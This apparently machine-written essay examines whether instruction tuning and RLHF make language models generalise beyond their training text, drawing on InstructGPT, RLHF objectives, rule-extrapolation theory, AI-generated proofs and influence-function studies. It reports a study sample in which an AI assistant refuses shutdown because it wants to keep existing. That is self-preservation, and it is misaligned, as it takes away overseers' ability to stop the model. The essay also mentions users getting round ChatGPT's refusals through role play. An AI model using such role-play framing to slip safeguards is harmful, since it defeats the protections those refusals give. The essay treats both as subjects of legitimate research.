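# Whether instruction tuning and RLHF extend language model generalisation beyond token-level similarity

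## How chat models are trained, and what similarity to training text means

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which developers then tune to answer people, using a much smaller collection of instructions, example answers and human judgements. Researchers disagree about how far the effects of this tuning extend beyond inputs similar to those in the tuning data.

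*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned its base model, GPT-3, on about 110,000 datapoints to make InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT later inherited. A language classifier labelled around 96% of the datapoints as English, and the team thought the true share might be 99% or more, since the classifier made mistakes. InstructGPT still followed instructions in other languages. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote the story in French. GPT-3, given the same request, produced more requests, such as one for a story about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods and another for a story about a young man in a distant era.

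Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate the behaviour, although they did not select among the outputs. They did not count how often the behaviour occurred, so this is more an anecdote than a measurement. They also noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

### Why English tuning carried over

Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, publicly asked why instruction following spread to new settings. In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he recalled asking for a summary in German and getting a good summary in English, and said that OpenAI did not know the mechanism. He contrasted this with ChatGPT's training to refuse requests for help with crimes, which users could get around by framing the request as role play. Leike knew of no explanation for why refusing had not spread to new settings as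 following instructions had.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, also found the language result hard to reconcile with current understanding, since one would expect tuning to affect mainly responses to the kinds of prompt it used. To look for a similar effect in images, they tuned an image generation model on prompts built from as few as 45 animals and three activities. The changes carried over to other animals, household objects and new activities such as taking an exam.

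Leike's question drew two main replies. On one account, a multilingual model does much of its processing in circuits (connected parts of the network that jointly carry out a computation) shared by many languages, while other parts convert each language at input and output. If tuning mostly alters the shared circuits, English examples will change behaviour in French as well. Later work supports the claim that languages share circuits. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined subject–verb agreement in 29 languages and five model families and found partly shared circuitry, with more sharing among languages that visibly mark agreement. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that interventions on a model's handling of a grammatical construction in one language also worked in others, well above the level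 of controls. But both studies concern grammar, and neither tests whether instruction tuning acts on the shared circuits, so that part of the account remains a conjecture.

The other reply is that competence at translation already explains the result. GPT-3 could read and write French before any tuning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that it translated into English from three other languages better than earlier systems trained without paired translations. The argument is that knowing the language and having learned to follow instructions are enough to explain the result, because "follow instructions" is a more natural lesson to draw from the examples than "follow instructions when they are in English".

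GPT-3 was equally competent in French but did not write the frog story. Competence therefore explains why InstructGPT could write it, but not why English examples made it do so. Those examples fit three different rules: answer in the user's language, always answer in English, or follow only English instructions. InstructGPT's behaviour was a mixture, which the "natural lesson" does not predict. The "natural lesson" also does not predict that refusals would fail, since the model could presumably recognise a request for help with a crime inside a role play.

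### From base model to chat model

After pretraining, the InstructGPT recipe adds supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. The frog request, this time in English, can illustrate each stage.

A base model continues a request as if it were the opening of a document. On the web, a line asking for a story may well appear in a list of similar lines, so more such lines are a reasonable continuation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

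In supervised tuning (SFT), a person writes a good response to the request and the model trains on that example. When the examples pair instructions with responses, the usual name is instruction tuning. OpenAI's contractors supplied responses for about 13,000 prompts. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

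Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the written response, $y_{<t}$ is the response before that token, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, with adjustable weights $\theta$. The penalty for each token grows as the probability the model gave it shrinks, from about 0.7 at one half to about 4.6 at one in a hundred. As Lambert notes, this is the pretraining loss with the prompt masked out, so the model learns to predict the frog story but not the request for it. Developers also put special markers around each user and model turn to mark where an answer should begin.

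Next, the developers train a reward model, which scores how good a response is. The tuned model writes several frog stories, between four and nine in OpenAI's case, and a contractor ranks them. Each ranking yields a set of pairs, and for one pair the loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $y_w$ the story the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half that the contractor prefers $y_w$; a lead of two points gives 88%. Ouyang and colleagues average this over all the pairs from a prompt. The scores are a rough stand-in for human judgement. In a test of five reward models, each predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for those inside it.

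The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes its own responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

In words: choose the model $\pi$ that earns the highest average reward on its own responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which for InstructGPT was the supervised model. The number $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. The penalty itself is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

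$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL penalty is zero when the new and old models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours responses the old one rarely gave. Without it, training could drift towards odd text that scores well because the reward model is imperfect. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining updates at this stage, because RLHF alone had lowered scores on several standard language tests.

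*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the exact solution to this objective. The best model multiplies the starting probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes a lively frog story with probability 0.2 and a dull one with probability 0.8, and the reward model scores them 2 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the lively story rises to about 0.65. With $\beta = 0.5$, a weaker penalty, it rises to about 0.93. A response with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero, so in theory RLHF only reweights responses the starting model could already write.

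That conclusion is weaker in practice for two reasons. Training algorithms only approximate the solution and, more importantly here, the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. An update that improves the English frog story also changes the response to the French request, and the objective doesn't specify how. Black and colleagues describe a clear example in their image model, which at first never succeeded on some training prompts, such as a dolphin riding a bike. Those prompts alone produced no successes to reward, so the model could improve on them only through what it learned from other prompts.

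Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards keeps the same objective, but $r$ comes from a program that checks the answer instead of from human preferences. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests, but not whether a frog story is charming. According to Lambert, the training of Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised tuning, then about a million preference pairs, and then only some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

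Several 2026 recipes that Lambert describes start with general supervised tuning, then train separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning, and finally train one model to match the specialists. Findings about InstructGPT therefore concern lighter tuning than current chat models receive.

### Overlap in wording and closeness in meaning

Whether a tuned model handles only inputs "similar" to its training text depends on what similar means. Token-level similarity is overlap in the words or word sequences of two texts, whatever they mean. A simple measure divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together. Take these two sentences:

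- The frog ate the fly.
- The fly ate the frog.

The two sentences share all four of their distinct words, so the overlap is 100%, even though the frog eats in one and is eaten in the other. The result depends heavily on the unit counted. The sentences share three of their five distinct two-word sequences and none of their three-word sequences. Conversely, "Begin immediately" and "Start right now" mean the same thing but have no words in common.

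Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning. Researchers usually measure it with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. A common score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as directions in space. The score is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An embedding model should place "Begin immediately" close to "Start right now". It may also place the two frog sentences close together, since they share a topic and all their words, so a high score does not guarantee the same meaning. Black and colleagues, who used a semantic measure called BERTScore to compare descriptions of images with the prompts for those images, also warned that small changes in the score can correspond to large differences in relevance.

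The French request shows why the two measures should be kept separate. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate the instructions in their data with "Write a story about a wise frog". The French request shares no words with it, yet both ask for a story about a frog. InstructGPT's success is therefore evidence against the idea that tuning works only where the wording matches. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that tuning works only where the training data contain something close in meaning, because English requests for stories are close in meaning to French ones.

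### Unfamiliar to the tuning data or to the pretraining data

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs in source or kind from the training data. A chat model has at least two sets of training data, so an input can be OOD for the tuning data but typical of the pretraining data.

French was rare in InstructGPT's tuning data. If 96% of the 110,000 datapoints were English, at most about 4,400 were in other languages, and if the share was 99%, about 1,100. These were spread over more than 20 languages. GPT-3's pretraining text was also mostly English, at 93% by word count, but it still contained a lot of French. *Beyond English* (2025) lists French at about 1.8% of that text, or some 3.5 billion tokens. The model had therefore seen plenty of French before the frog request, but few instructions in French. Ouyang and colleagues did find French among the languages in their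 prompts, so a sceptic could argue that those few examples explain the model's response.

Conversely, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's turn appear throughout tuning data but would be rare in ordinary web text. An instruction in a cipher invented after training ended would be out of distribution for both.

"The model generalises" can mean that tuning on one kind of input changed behaviour on another kind that pretraining had covered at length, or that the model copes with inputs unlike anything in the pretraining or tuning data. The French story is evidence for the first claim but almost no evidence for the second, which is stronger and much harder to test. Researchers who tune a model themselves know what they put into the tuning data, but to show that an input is OOD for the pretraining data, they would have to search billions or trillions of tokens, which the developers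 of many commercial models have never released.

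## The argument that good answers only echo training text

Hardly anyone outside the developers can search everything that went into a chat model's training. When the model answers well, a sceptic can therefore suspect that the training text held something very like the answer. Written out in steps, the suspicion becomes an argument:

1. Training rewards a model for matching text that people wrote.
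2. People mostly test the model on inputs close to that text.
3. On such inputs, a model that can only rework nearby examples would score as well as one that has learned something more general.
4. Good behaviour on those inputs is therefore no evidence about behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

The argument's description of training fits pretraining and supervised tuning. It fits RLHF less well, because RLHF rewards the model for responses it generates itself. A sceptic can easily repair the argument by pointing out that the reward model learned from human judgements on ordinary prompts, so nothing in RLHF directly rewards good behaviour on unusual ones.

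The conclusion leaves open whether the model would do well or badly on unfamiliar inputs. Many people who use the argument go further and claim that models do badly on them, which needs separate evidence.

### From stochastic parrots to AI safety

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the strong form of this argument its slogan. It was published the year before InstructGPT and discusses models such as BERT and GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using the probabilities of how those forms combine but not their meaning.

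One reason Bender and colleagues gave is that language pairs forms with meanings, while the training data contain only the forms. Another is that models can score well on tests by using accidental cues, which experiments had exposed by changing the test data. For example, if the right answers in a reading test contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones, a model can score well by looking for "not", and its score will fall once someone rewrites the test to remove the imbalance.

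"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also offers an explanation for why fluent output impresses people. It argues that readers automatically try to work out what a speaker believes and intends, even when there is no speaker, and so supply most of the coherence themselves. In one of its examples, GPT-3 produced a series of questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, including a detailed biography of its leader.

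Much of this argument is about meaning, not generalisation. A system that does not understand meaning could still apply a rule of grammar or algebra to new expressions. The accidental cues are evidence about generalisation, but only for particular models on particular tests. The phrase about stitching is a claim about how all language models work, and only research on the models could show whether it is true.

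Some people concerned with AI safety also suspect that current neural networks generalise poorly, and argue that this is why language models have been benign. Others had found it reassuring that the models learn only to predict text, but on this argument the objective has little to do with it, since systems trained by reinforcement learning, with quite different objectives, have been benign in the same ways. If the argument is right, better generalisation would remove the protection, and it would be a mistake to assume that a model that generalises extremely well keeps the safety properties of a weaker one.

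Bender and colleagues attribute the limits of language models to learning from form alone. In the safety argument, these limits are temporary, and the danger is that later networks will not have them. But the evidence for poor generalisation in the safety argument is harmless behaviour, not a direct measurement, and harmless behaviour could have other causes, such as a lack of skill.

### Four claims and what each predicts

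Sceptics and their opponents often run together four claims about tuned models:

- **Overlap claim:** a tuned model answers well only where the input shares wording with its training text.
- **Coverage claim:** it answers well only where its training text holds something close in meaning.
- **Elicitation claim:** tuning brings out what pretraining already taught and adds no reach of its own.
- **Extension claim:** tuning makes a model behave well on inputs where the base model, however well prompted, would not.

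Overlap and coverage concern which inputs a tuned model handles well, while elicitation and extension concern what tuning contributed. Someone who accepts the elicitation claim can still believe that models generalise very widely, provided they attribute this to pretraining. The extension claim could be true even if tuning taught a new task well but changed nothing on inputs unlike its examples. A full answer to the sceptic would therefore have to show extension on inputs far from the tuning data.

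Researchers have several ways to test these claims, and the claims lead to different expectations:

| Test | Overlap | Coverage | Elicitation | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace an answer to the training texts that most affected it | Those texts share its wording | They share its subject or method, perhaps in other words | Pretraining texts supply the substance | Tuning examples supply some of it |
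| Compare a base model with its tuned version | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | A good prompt closes the gap | A gap remains however good the prompt |
| Remove or narrow the instructions in the tuning data | Good behaviour shrinks to the remaining wordings | It shrinks to the remaining subjects, unless pretraining covers the rest | Much of it survives | What the model can do depends on what the examples taught |
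| Try inputs unlike the tuning data | Scores fall when the wording is new to all the training text | Scores fall when the content is new to it | The tuned model does no better than a well-prompted base model | The tuned model does better |
| Keep the meaning and change the wording, or the reverse | New wording defeats the model, and familiar wording misleads it | The model copes with new wording for familiar content | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |
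| Train on a narrow set of examples | Conduct changes only on similar wording | Conduct changes only on related content | Wide changes are possible if pretraining taught the wider pattern | Wide changes can go beyond what any prompt would draw out |

No single row is enough to decide among all four claims. For instance, InstructGPT's French story is evidence against the overlap claim but little evidence against the coverage claim. It doesn't rule out the elicitation claim either, because a better prompt might have produced the same story from GPT-3.

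### Equal loss, different behaviour

Theory supports the modest conclusion. Developers judge a language model partly by its test loss, the average penalty for its predictions on new text from the same source as the training data. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that two models with the same test loss, even the lowest possible, can behave quite differently on other inputs.

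Their simplest example is an artificial language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Two rules define it:

- R1: the numbers of a's and b's match.
- R2: an a never follows a b.

The prompt abaa already breaks R2, so it never occurs in the training data and no continuation can make it grammatical. A model can still satisfy R1 by adding bb to make abaabb, which has three of each letter. A different model might add aa instead and break both rules. Reizinger and colleagues use the term "rule extrapolation" for following one rule on a prompt that has already broken another.

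Test loss cannot distinguish these two models. Apart from a constant, it equals the KL divergence between the true distribution of sentences, $p$, and the model's distribution, $q$. The divergence is a sum over the beginnings of sentences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s:\,p(s)>0} p(s)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the beginning of a sentence, $p(s)$ is how often it occurs, and the last term measures how far the model's prediction of the next token is from the truth. After aab, for example, the next token is always b, so any probability the model gives to another token worsens its score. The string abaa has probability zero and adds nothing to the sum, so a model can predict anything after it and still have a perfect score.

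Reizinger and colleagues then trained a transformer, the type of network used in chat models, on this language and gave it ungrammatical prompts eight tokens long. Averaged over 20 training runs, 43.7% of its completions obeyed R1, compared with none for an untrained network. They trained two more models with an extra term in the loss, using helpful examples for one and poisoned examples for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of rule extrapolation varied widely. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) extended the idea to other formal languages built from several rules. With the prompt bbaab, for instance, adding a single a restores the balance that R1 requires.

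A fair objection is that few strings in natural language have a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues reply that very rare strings raise almost the same problem. Suppose a certain prompt makes up one in a billion of the text openings a model is given, and the correct next token has probability 0.6 against 0.4 for a wrong one. A model that swaps the two numbers will always rank the wrong token higher, yet its loss rises by less than a ten-billionth. The paper uses this kind of swap in a proof about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The proof shows that, in a simplified setting, any model with this ability has a counterpart without it whose loss is arbitrarily close, provided the prompts are long enough and therefore rare enough.

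Two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same outputs, but tuning them on the same data may then change those outputs in different ways. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models with equal pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after tuning.

Low loss therefore does not determine how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs. The same is true of supervised tuning, which uses the same form of loss, so English examples alone could not determine which language InstructGPT would answer in.

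None of this shows that models actually fail. The loss did not favour R1 on broken prompts, yet the network followed the rule in over two-fifths of cases, though it broke it in more than half. Training evidently favours some of the solutions that fit the data over others, which researchers call an inductive bias. Reizinger and colleagues propose studying these biases because they determine what the loss leaves open. A two-letter language is a poor basis for predicting whether chat models will succeed or fail.

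### Confusing the training objective with what the model learned

A sceptic who holds the strong form of this argument needs a reason to think that a network rewarded for matching text learns only to match it. Critics of the argument reply that phrases such as "just pattern matching" or "just autocomplete" accurately describe the training but prove little about what the network learned.

A small network trained only to match answers can learn a method for computing them. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round to zero at 113 as hours do at 12. The network soon memorised its training sums but kept failing on held-out sums until much later in training, when its errors on them suddenly fell away. The researchers examined the weights and found a procedure that turns numbers into rotations of a circle and combines the rotations. However,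 the held-out sums came from the same table as the training sums, so the experiment does not test the network on unfamiliar inputs.

Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence on the overlap claim, from a much larger model. They trained a version of Google's PaLM further on technical text, and it solved about half the problems in a mathematics test called MATH. They searched the training data for the 100 problems it did best on and found none of them. Changing the wording or the numbers did not lower its scores. Its solutions also did not resemble the official ones in wording, except where the answers were very short.

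Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that this view confuses the process that shaped a system with how the system works. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander considers learning a closer comparison. According to a prominent theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still learns to add. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped the mechanisms inside a language model, but those mechanisms need not resemble a table of which token tends to follow which.

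His example from inside a model is the task of deciding where to break a line of text, which really is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude does this. Claude has to track how many characters the line already has and compare that with the usual line length. It represents these quantities as positions along spirals in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating one spiral against another. This is very different from counting which tokens usually precede a line break.

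The reply is effective against the inference that a model trained to predict text can only repeat it. It is less helpful for unfamiliar inputs, as another of Alexander's examples shows. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy is using a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction, in conditions far from those that shaped it. A sophisticated mechanism can still do something unexpected in a new setting, which is close to what Reizinger and colleagues showed with their artificial language.

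### Proofs that no training text contained

Open problems in mathematics allow a harder test of the strong form, because a model cannot copy a solution that nobody has written.

One such problem was finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that will join a group of towns. An algorithm runs in linear time if its work grows in proportion to the size of the network. A linear-time algorithm that relied on random choices already existed. The best one without random choices exceeded linear time by a factor of the inverse Ackermann function, which grows almost imperceptibly. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) removed that factor. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes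 the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. The researchers checked the work, then simplified and clarified it.

The result was one of many. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December, djbinder (2026) wrote that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. These included the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's internal models. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Aaronson announced it under the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, which he later explained to indignant readers was ironic.

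Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that only 78 of the 372 results OpenAI released in October were counterexamples, which a sceptic might discount because a patient search can sometimes find one without much insight. They put the average effort per result at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used in earlier work. OpenAI's model solved roughly one in eleven of the 4,000 or so problems it attempted. That is an extraordinary rate for major open problems, though the model failed on most of them.

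These results refute the idea that a model's good answers only echo its training text. A model that could only echo would, at best, have given what usually follows a statement of the spanning tree problem, which is the known algorithms and a remark that the problem is open. On a strict reading, the overlap claim survives, because it is about inputs, and the statement of the problem appears all over the literature. Only the answer was missing from the training text. But the claim loses its most natural explanation, that a model answers well by reproducing the text it has matched. Contradicting the claim itself would require a model to answer well when the wording of the input is new. Copying may still account for many everyday answers, since a model that can find a new proof can also repeat familiar text.

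The solutions may already have been in the training text, as does happen with obscure problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where 111 entries changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of those problems had been solved years earlier, and the change only recorded the rediscovery of a solution. An overlooked solution is much less likely for spanning trees, which specialists had worked on for decades. An exercise called First Proof was designed to keep solutions out of the training text. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports that the organisers posed research-level lemmas, small theorems used to prove larger ones, and kept their own proofs encrypted until a deadline. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that 30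 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade a later round, in which seven of the ten problems got a passing grade across four AI systems.

The results are also consistent with the coverage claim. *Proofs and Prompts*, a site run by mathematicians, collected responses to OpenAI's October release in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One came from Roman Sauer, whose favourite technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. Sauer found the technique, along with two papers that use it, in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". So the technique was probably in the training text, but its use on those problems was new. Aaronson likewise notes that recent AI proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, end with a diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field.

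Other proofs have less obvious precedents. The same release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the first reaction of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She said the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" unlike the ones specialists had been using. A defender of the coverage claim could answer that the training text surely held codes of some kind, but if any shared ingredient counts as "close in meaning", the claim would also cover nearly every proof by a human mathematician and would no longer be much of a criticism.

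### Why the proofs do not credit tuning

Testing the extension claim requires a comparison with a base model, which the mathematical results do not provide. The systems behind them went through pretraining and several kinds of tuning, then used hours of computing on each problem. Any of these could explain their success. Pretraining on the mathematical literature may have supplied the ideas, and tuning may have done little more than get the model to write them down. In that case, the elicitation claim would be right.

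Even if tuning deserves the credit, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is a more likely source of the gains than instruction tuning or RLHF, because a program can check a proof in Lean. To separate the contributions, researchers would have to tune copies of one base model in different ways and give every copy the same problems and computing time. OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of its 372 results, as Leech and colleagues point out, so outsiders cannot repeat most of the attempts even with a single model.

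A proof is also evidence of skill, whereas instruction tuning and RLHF are largely meant to shape conduct, meaning whether a model does what the user asked and turns down harmful requests. A skilled model can still misbehave, as ChatGPT did when users got round its refusals with role play.

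## Tracing answers back to the training text

Another approach is to start with a single answer and look for the training texts that made it more likely, since a model's skill at proofs does not show which texts those were. They should share the answer's wording if the overlap claim is right, but need only be close to it in meaning if the coverage claim is right.

Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate how much a training text affected a model's answer, and they require no retraining. Measuring the effect directly would take a separate training run for each text, with that text left out. Searching for similar passages would not be enough, because a passage can resemble an answer without having affected it.

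### How influence functions work

The method starts from a hypothetical question: if the training data had contained one more copy of a certain text, how would the probability of this answer have changed? Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the method up to language models with as many as 52 billion weights. Earlier work had stopped at about 300 million. For a training text $z$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the estimate is

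$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training text, a list of how fast that loss rises as each weight grows. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
2. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights move. Where it curves sharply, the other training texts leave the weights little room to shift. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts the push from one text into the shift that would follow.
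3. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ lists how the log probability of the answer responds to each weight. Multiplying this list by the shift, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the estimated change.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the answer is equally sensitive to both. One text pushes the first weight by 2, and another pushes the second weight by 1. Judged by gradients alone, the first text matters twice as much. But if the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, dividing each push by the curvature gives shifts of 0.2 and 1, so the second text matters five times as much.

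A score of 1 means one extra copy of the text would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7, while a score of 0.1 means multiplying it by about 1.1.

The Hessian of a large model is too big to compute exactly. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 52 billion weights has a Hessian with about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. It may also have no inverse, because many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a related matrix and added a small constant along its diagonal to guarantee an inverse. They approximated this matrix with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix mainly from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have a million each.

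The other step that takes a lot of compute is calculating the gradient of every candidate text. Doing this for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first kept only the 10,000 texts whose words best matched the prompt and answer. This tests the overlap claim poorly, because it discards texts that share a meaning but few words. The second compressed the gradients for many prompts and answers so that a single pass over the data could serve them all. The team used it to scan at least 10 million passages without filtering them by wording, and most of the main findings come from that scan.

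Grosse and colleagues checked the scores against the effect of giving one text extra weight while keeping the model close to its final weights and predictions. They did not check them against full retraining, which would have taken far too much computation. The scores may therefore also miss effects that depend on large changes during training, such as the formation of a new circuit.

### From shared words to shared themes

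Grosse and colleagues compared four models, ranging from 810 million to 52 billion weights. Many of their test cases came from conversations with an AI assistant. In one, a person tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it would like to continue existing and learning.

For the smallest model, all of the top 20 influential texts shared short token sequences with this exchange but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One described Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing" under their own authority. Another was about an Israeli government that had no right to "continue existing".

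For the largest model, the top texts shared few tokens with the exchange but had a common theme. The most influential was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Other test cases followed the same pattern:

| Prompt and answer | Influential text, 810 million weights | Influential text, 52 billion weights |
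|---|---|---|
| A sum about selling clips to friends | A lawsuit about the clips on a lift | A worked example about average numbers of friends |
| A search program with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same kind of search in another programming language, with ordinary names |
| A joke biography of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister, which mentions the band Nickelback | A post about Nickelback | Satire about British politics |

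For the clips and the search program, the large-model examples ranked second and third, but the texts above them were also about mathematics or code.

The results for the smallest model fit the overlap claim, and those for the largest fit the coverage claim better. Size made less difference for simple facts. When the models completed a sentence about how economists measure inflation, the influential texts often contained the answer, even for the smallest model.

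Grosse and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect copying. They chose six famous passages that the assistant could complete, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The most influential texts always contained the passage. Apart from such cases, they found no clear example of the assistant copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. In the largest model, influence scores above 0.1 were rare, and no text reached 1 for the eight answers they plotted. Typical answers therefore seem to draw on a great many texts, each with a small effect.

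The examples may make the large model look somewhat more abstract than it is. Grosse and colleagues usually set aside texts whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether such texts were errors of the method or real effects. If some were real, the filter removed evidence for the overlap claim. However, they applied the filter to every model, so it does not easily explain the difference between large and small ones.

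Another experiment is relevant to InstructGPT's French story about a frog. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the ten English texts most influential for the original influenced the translations. The influence was negligible for the smallest model and grew with model size. A second test, on the composition of water, showed the same pattern. English text can therefore affect what a large model does in other languages, even when the wording has almost nothing in common.

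None of this measures what tuning adds. The answers came from a tuned assistant, but the four models analysed were only pretrained, and all were smaller than the assistant's model. The scores indicate which texts made a pretrained model more likely to give an answer, but they do not explain why the tuned assistant chose that answer over another, for example why it refused to be shut down instead of agreeing. Extending the method to tuning is difficult because the result depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining and on the details of the training algorithm.

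### Why word order matters

Grosse and colleagues found that influential texts nearly always mentioned things in the same order as the prompt and answer, which fits neither claim well. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the answer "George Washington", the office came before the name in the influential texts.

To test this, they invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They then wrote possible training sentences and measured how much each would influence the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", cut the influence sharply. Deleting everything but the name did not reduce it further, so the fact itself contributed almost none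 of the remaining influence.

The reversed sentence has the same words and meaning as the original, so the pair should score highly on both token-level and semantic similarity. A reworded sentence shares fewer words with the original but kept its influence. Neither kind of similarity is therefore enough to predict which texts will help.

Translation had the same weakness. For a prompt that asked for Mandarin after English, one training text that put the English first had a score of 0.116. Reversing the order reduced the score to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

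Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation. A network's lower layers are the first to process the words it has already read, but its upper layers form the detailed predictions. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" mostly changes how the lower layers represent the name, which does little to help the upper layers predict the name. They caution that full training might still connect the two orders through changes that influence functions cannot capture.

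### What the scores detect

Influence scores are useful evidence only if they pick out the texts that matter. One way to check is to estimate influence by a different route. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They add small random changes to a trained model's weights many times and record two losses each time, one on a training text and one on the test text. The influence is the negative covariance of the two:

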